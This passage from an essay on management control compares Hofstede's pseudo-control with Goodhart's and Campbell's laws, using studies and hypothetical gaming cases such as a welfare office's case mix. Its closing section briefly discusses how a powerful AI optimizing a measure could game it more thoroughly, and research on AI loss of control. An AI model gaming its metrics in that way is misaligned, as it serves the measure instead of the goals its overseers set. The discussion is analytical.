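Two of Hofstede's four questions, about objectives and about the effects of interventions, correspond to the two in James Thompson's 1967 scheme. Hofstede added the questions about measurability and repetition. In 1979 Michael Earl and Anthony Hopwood used two dimensions much like Thompson's to ask what accounting information is for. Van Elsacker, ter Bogt and van Helden summarize their scheme in *Role Variations of Performance Measurement in Dutch Local Government*. Accounting can work as an "answering machine" when objectives and causes are both certain, and as a "learning machine" when only the causes are uncertain. When people disagree about objectives, figures should ideally support a dialogue, but Earl and Hopwood suspected that people more often use them as ammunition. This is a useful addition to Hofstede, who explained why numbers can't settle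 a political dispute but said less about why the parties keep producing them.

William Ouchi's 1979 scheme has three forms of control: markets, bureaucracies and clans. Which one suits an organization depends on what it knows and can measure. Managers can supervise behavior if they know how the work produces results, and they can control results if outputs are measurable. If neither holds, they have to rely on shared values and rituals. But van Elsacker and colleagues, following earlier critics, note that Ouchi implicitly assumed agreement on goals, so his scheme has no counterpart to political control.

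Ouchi's scheme handles unmeasurable outputs better than Hofstede's tree, which leads to judgment whether or not managers know how to do the work. Nobody can measure exactly how comfortable a dying patient is, but hospital managers may know that timely pain relief helps, and they can check that nurses provide it. Hofstede might have called this a surrogate measure, but it measures what nurses do, and managers can use it even when they cannot measure the result.

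These schemes belong to contingency theory, which holds that the right control system depends on the organization and its environment. The theory was popular but not well tested. In 2007 Pollanen found that researchers had hardly addressed how well different controls work in different contexts, and that even the evidence on budgets was often inconsistent and limited to manufacturing. Some critics thought scholars had conceived the theory to justify contradictory findings. Research on management control also developed separately from research on performance management in government. In *Management control and public sector performance management* (2019), van Helden and Reichard were still discussing what the public-sector field could learn from management control research.

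### Does matching control to the activity help?

Speklé and Verbeeten tested the idea most directly in *The use of performance measurement systems in the public sector*. They surveyed 101 public organizations to see whether performance depends on how managers use measurements and on contractibility, which roughly combines Hofstede's first three conditions. Using measurements for incentives was associated with worse performance, but the association was weaker where contractibility was high. Exploratory use was associated with better performance at every level of contractibility.

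The incentive result fits Hofstede's expectation that target-based control does more damage where his conditions fail. But high contractibility only reduced the harm, so the result is less favorable to such control than Hofstede was in 1981. It seems to support his older advice against tying money to budget results more than it supports his four questions. The exploratory result counts against a broad reading of "bound to fail", because measurement apparently helped even where goals were vague and outputs hard to measure. But the survey can't establish cause and effect. Managers may turn to incentives because their organization is already performing poorly.

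The survey also can't separate judgmental from political control. An organization can score low on contractibility because people dispute its goals or because nobody can measure its results, and Hofstede wanted to keep these cases apart. A follow-up, *Management control, results-oriented culture and public sector performance* (Verbeeten and Speklé, 2015), used structural equation modelling to estimate the relationships among controls, culture and performance simultaneously.

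Case studies from the Dutch city of Leeuwarden are closer to the political category. Van Elsacker and colleagues interviewed eleven city managers to find policy fields with different levels of conflict and routine, and chose sewerage, economic policy, welfare payments and spatial planning. They held about five interviews on each field and read the planning documents for 2004 and 2005. The uses of performance measurement only partly matched their predictions.

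Welfare payments were the most awkward case for the theory. Central government wanted fewer claimants, the city council wanted temporary jobs for the unemployed, and the managers wanted the process to run smoothly. Yet control was tight, and officials used figures in almost every way the researchers had listed, because mistakes carried large financial and legal risks. Disputed aims evidently don't prevent measurement. Hofstede could reply that much of the welfare measurement was itself political, since officials relied on it to argue for bigger budgets and paid less attention to variances. In sewerage, where the objectives were clear, politicians hardly looked at the figures. Hofstede gave three causes of ambiguity, which were conflict, ignorance and rapid change, but the objectives in spatial planning seemed to be vague on purpose, to allow flexibility.

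More recent work looks at individual employees rather than organizations. Van der Kolk and colleagues surveyed 105 similar public-sector departments for *The Impact of Management Control on Employee Motivation and Performance* (2019). *Management control and autonomous motivation in the public sector* (Petersen and Hubers, 2026) reports that the survey linked control through training, selection and shared values to intrinsic motivation, and control through results to extrinsic motivation. But the survey covered only Dutch municipal departments with fairly clear goals.

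The Dutch police, whom Petersen and Hubers studied themselves, do a wider mix of work. Processing a traffic violation is highly contractible, and building trust in a neighborhood is not. In late 2024, 400 of the 1,800 employees they approached completed a survey about the controls they worked under, the contractibility of their work, and their autonomous motivation, meaning how far they found the work interesting or personally important. If $c$ is contractibility in standard deviations from the average, the full model gives

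$$\text{effect of results controls on motivation} = -0.04 + 0.34\,c.$$

The effect of results controls is close to zero for average work and about +0.30 for work one standard deviation more contractible than average. Petersen and Hubers describe these controls as largely neutral where outcomes are intangible, but their equation gives an effect of −0.38 for work one standard deviation less contractible than average. That estimate is imprecise (the effect changes by 0.34 per standard deviation, with a standard error of 0.16), though it is in the direction Hofstede would have predicted.

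However, the measure of results controls was weak. It relied heavily on one item about rewards for good results, so the finding may concern recognition more than targets and feedback. Contractibility also made no significant difference to the effects of the other types of control. One of these, which the researchers call personnel control, covers training, careful selection, clear job descriptions and room to work independently. It was associated with higher motivation across the different kinds of police work. Hofstede's tree doesn't include personnel control, which is odd because judgmental control depends heavily on who does the judging.

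## How far Hofstede anticipated Goodhart's law

Hofstede's main argument concerns a different failure from the one Goodhart's law describes, although his attack on measured targets can look like an early version of the law. His closest match to the law is pseudo-control, an idea he drew from his 1967 study of budgeting.

The law comes from a remark by the British economist Charles Goodhart at a conference in Sydney in 1975. He said that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when people try to use it for control. Central banks had set targets for the money supply because it had been a useful predictor. In a later account, which the blog post *goodharts law* (2018) reproduces, Goodhart recalled that the oil shock and high inflation of 1973–74 could have weakened such relationships anyway. He found it remarkable that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the chosen targets. He had meant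 the "law" as a humorous throwaway line.

Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns regularities that are real rather than coincidental but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

### No good measure, or a good measure spoiled

Goodhart's law presupposes a measure that was useful to begin with, and Hofstede argues that many activities lack one. If nobody can measure what a peacetime army achieves, for example, there is no good measure that pressure could make unreliable.

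The law also presupposes a goal. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, points out that Goodhart and the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who stated a similar law, both assumed that the goal is coherent and understood. Manheim therefore treats conflicting goals as a separate problem, as when the members of a committee want different things and there may be no metric that serves them all. Hofstede's prison has the same problem, and Goodhart's law does little to explain it.

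The two failures call for different checks. Managers can use Hofstede's four questions to check whether they have a sound measure now. Because of Goodhart's law, they also need to check whether it will stay sound once people's budgets or careers depend on it. Hofstede required a surrogate measure to be sensible and acceptable to the people involved, but he did not require it to stay sound in use. Acceptance could even be a bad sign, since staff have a reason to welcome a measure on which they can improve their score without much effort.

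### Pseudo-control and the four responses

In the 1967 study, Hofstede identified four ways people "short-circuit" a control system. The invented examples below again use the chair workshop, which has spent €46,000 against a target of €40,000.

| Response | In the workshop | The next variance report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change the objective | The manager talks head office into a target of €46,000 | On target |
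| Change the measurement | The manager books €6,000 of wages to another department | On target |
| Make unintended changes along with the intended ones | The manager cuts overtime, and also skips a coat of varnish | On target |
| Withdraw | Workers stay at home, strike or quit | Probably off target |

The first three responses produce pseudo-control, in which the system shows an equilibrium although nobody is controlling the process. Withdrawal does not produce pseudo-control, presumably because the trouble is visible. Hofstede counted absenteeism as withdrawal too, and called it "striking individually".

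The third response is the hardest to detect because the workshop really has spent only €40,000. An auditor will find nothing wrong in the accounts, and the loss will appear when customers return the chairs.

The first response, raising the target, can be a sensible correction, for example when timber has become more expensive. But the variance report looks the same when head office has simply given in to a persuasive manager.

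All this can happen in work that passes Hofstede's four tests. The workshop has an agreed aim, a measurable cost, known remedies and a new round every month. Hofstede named pseudo-control as a danger even in relatively routine situations. Pseudo-control is therefore a different problem from the one in the 1978 paper, and much closer to Goodhart's.

Besides self-control, Hofstede recommended removing the psychological rewards for pseudo-control by rewarding interest in the process, not in the measurements. Such interest is hard to reward using numbers. If the company pays a bonus for each chair the crew inspects, it creates another measurement to game. If a foreman decides who cares about the work, the company is relying on judgment, even though the workshop's output is easy to count. Self-control has a similar limit. A crew has no reason to fool itself with its own tally, but it may still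 want to fool the company if the company checks the result against a standard.

### The sales office

The sales office that capped car expenses is a less obvious case. It stayed within its expense budget while the business suffered, which fits Hofstede's definition of pseudo-control well, although he did not use the term for it.

Nobody had to cheat for this to happen. The salesmen stopped driving when the money ran out, and the expense figures were accurate.

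Whether this is also a case of Goodhart's law depends on what car expenses indicated before the cap. If, among offices with similar sales, those with lower car expenses had been better run, low expenses would have been a useful sign of efficiency until the cap made them a sign of idle salesmen. If car expenses had never been related to efficiency, the office just picked a bad target.

### A welfare office with a target

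A hypothetical welfare office shows how a count of clients can stop being useful. The office has 100 staff hours a month. An easy case takes 2 hours and yields 1 unit of benefit, and a hard case takes 10 hours and yields 8. The office normally handles 10 easy and 8 hard cases a month, so it serves 18 clients and produces 74 units of benefit.

Suppose staff hours vary a little from month to month but the mix of cases stays the same. Each client then corresponds to 74/18, or about 4.1, units of benefit, and head office can safely use the number of clients as a guide to the benefit. It now sets a target of 30 clients. By the old ratio, this should produce about 123 units. The staff meet the target with no extra hours:

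| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Hours | Clients | Benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the target | 10 | 8 | 100 | 18 | 74 |
| After the target | 25 | 5 | 100 | 30 | 65 |

Each hard case they drop makes room for five easy ones, for a net gain of four clients and a net loss of 3 units of benefit. The number of clients and the total benefit used to rise together, but under the target, benefit falls as the number of clients rises.

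Comparing the hours worked with the standard hours for each type of case would not reveal the problem, because both mixes come to 100 standard hours. Counting easy and hard cases separately would reveal it. If head office requires at least 10 easy and 8 hard cases, the staff need all 100 hours to meet this requirement honestly, and the benefit returns to 74.

But the staff can also game separate counts. If they record three of their 25 easy cases as hard, the report shows 22 easy and 8 hard cases. Both figures meet their targets, but the benefit is still 65. An outsider who checks the files could catch the false entries. The risk would be real in an organization like Hulshof's, where the professionals design the classification themselves.

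The staff could also close each hard case after 5 hours instead of 10, which would leave time for 30 easy cases alongside the 8 hard ones. If a half-finished hard case yields only 2 units, the total benefit falls to 46, although every case is in the right category. Head office would have to find out what happened to the clients afterwards to notice this, which also takes staff time.

### Ridgway, Campbell, Kerr and Sayles

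V. F. Ridgway described similar behavior in 1956, eleven years before Hofstede's budgeting study. James Martin, an accounting professor, summarizes Ridgway's cases. In one, managers judged interviewers at a public employment service by how many interviews they held. The interviewers hurried, and very few applicants found jobs. In another, investigators in a law enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month. Towards the end of each month, they filled it with easy cases and left harder, more urgent ones waiting.

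Ridgway also considered whether measuring more things would solve the problem. According to Martin, he objected that multiple measures leave each employee to judge whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another. With separate counts, the welfare office's staff would still have to judge how best to use a spare 10 hours. They could use a composite score with fixed weights to decide, but a composite that the US Air Force used still brought role conflicts, lower morale and antagonism between crews. Ness Labs' *The fallacy of “what gets measured gets managed”* quotes a passage in which Ridgway called quantitative measures "undoubtedly useful" tools but warned that "the cure is sometimes worse than the disease".

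Campbell's law, from the mid-1970s, is that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. These two effects roughly match Hofstede's second and third responses. Campbell's example of police clearance rates, the share of crimes solved, shows both. Some police departments improved the rate by not recording complaints, which changed only the number. In other cases, burglars got lighter sentences for confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including, it seems, some they had not committed, so the practice also changed the justice the system delivered.

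Campbell was also thinking of PPBS, and he associated both clearance rates and the "body count" of the Vietnam War with its spirit. But Hofstede thought PPBS demanded measures of output that did not exist, while Campbell worried about what happens to an indicator after officials begin to rely on it. The body count arguably had both problems. The number of enemy dead was a poor guide to who was winning, and it became a worse one when commanders judged battalions by it.

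Steven Kerr's 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" gives the example of universities, which hope for good teaching but reward publications. In Kerr's folly, the reward can be attached to the wrong thing from the start, so there need not be a good measure that later fails. On one reading, the reward in the sales office was attached to the wrong thing from the start.

Hofstede cited Leonard Sayles, who wrote in 1972 of the "tendency for easily quantified measures to drive out more subjective ones". In a footnote to his discussion of surrogate measures, Hofstede called this a "Gresham's Law of output measurement", after the rule that bad money drives out good, but he did not develop the idea. Sayles's point connects the two failures, because an organization that can't measure what it wants may start measuring what it can, and its staff then work towards that.

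Hofstede's four responses precede Goodhart's remark by eight years, but he wasn't the first to describe the problem, and he didn't state a general law about how pressure affects a statistical relationship. Manheim thinks Campbell discovered the problem before Goodhart, but Ridgway's cases are older than either man's law, and Campbell cited them. Hofstede's 1981 bibliography doesn't list Ridgway, Campbell, Goodhart or Kerr, so the evidence supports a parallel rather than an influence.

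### Which kind of Goodhart's law?

In 2018 Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants, which helps to show how much of it Hofstede's cases cover.

The regressional variant arises because a measure reflects luck or other factors as well as the goal. In Manheim's example, height and basketball skill go together, but the very tallest players are unlikely to be the very best. Hofstede's 1981 article has no case of this. A hypothetical one would be a company that promotes the foreman with the lowest costs in March, when those low costs were partly due to luck.

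In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range no longer holds at extreme values. The sales office may be partly an example, since cutting a few wasteful trips could have raised profits but stopping all trips could not.

The sales office fits the causal variant better. In this variant, the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing the measure doesn't bring about the goal. Manheim describes a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so grades students on how many questions they ask. The students then ask questions that get in the way of learning. Similarly, an efficient sales office may have low car expenses, but forcing the expenses down does not make an office efficient.

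In the adversarial variant, people exploit the measure for their own purposes. Booking wages to another department is a clear case. Skipping a coat of varnish is adversarial if the manager knows the chairs will suffer, but closer to causal if the manager honestly thinks one coat is enough. Hofstede's scheme doesn't distinguish these cases, although they need different remedies. Better information might help an honest manager, but a dishonest one would need checking.

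Persuading head office to raise a cost target fits none of the four variants of Goodhart's law, because recorded cost still accurately measures actual cost and only the standard has changed. Pseudo-control therefore includes a case that Goodhart's law does not, but it leaves out the effects of luck.

### Professionals under output measurement

In a 2018 study, Berend van der Kolk and Wesley Kaufmann looked for such responses by interviewing 34 professionals and supervisors in three Dutch municipalities. According to IE University's *Can Performance Metrics Harm Performance?*, many of the professionals saw their work as results-driven but recognized that the results were hard to measure. The researchers interpreted this as cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

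The professionals reduced the discomfort by concentrating on the parts of their jobs that were easy to measure, and some paid less attention to the rest. Some, for instance, no longer "connected" with colleagues after their employer introduced performance measurement. This resembles Hofstede's third response, since the measured work gets done and something unmeasured suffers. It also shows how his two problems can combine, because the work was hard to measure and the available measures then changed what people did.

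The study gives a reason for this behavior that doesn't depend on bonuses or dishonesty, which is useful because Hofstede's list describes what people do more than why. But its evidence is what people said in 34 interviews in three municipalities, which can't establish how common the behavior is or how much it harms results. The professionals might also have grown distant from their colleagues for other reasons, such as a heavier workload.

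*Perversity in public service performance measurement* (2005) comes closer to Hofstede's own diagnosis. Drawing on the British public sector, it argues that measurement can have dysfunctional consequences even when people have the best of intentions. It partly blames the fact that control is the dominant motive for measuring, combined with "an unthinking use" of cybernetic metaphors. On this view, the thermostat model itself encourages managers to create the conditions for Goodhart's law.

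### Control loops and AI

Manheim and Garrabrant, writing partly with AI in mind, argued that the damage depends on how much effort goes into optimizing a measure, so a powerful AI system could do much more damage. The welfare office's staff found one profitable change in the mix of cases. A system that searched every possible mix, category and closing date would probably find more.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) build on cybernetics and management control, the fields Hofstede wrote about. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires the ability to set and reset goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough variety in the available responses; and sufficient alignment between the goals of the parts and the whole. In the welfare office, the loop works and the staff meet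 their target of 30 clients, but that target no longer serves the goal of helping people. Chin and colleagues also count a group that can't come together to choose goals as having lost some control. Hofstede treated disputed goals as a reason to use political control. On either account, people can have trouble controlling an outcome without any machine taking over, and Chin and colleagues argue that AI far below superintelligence can already cause such losses of control.
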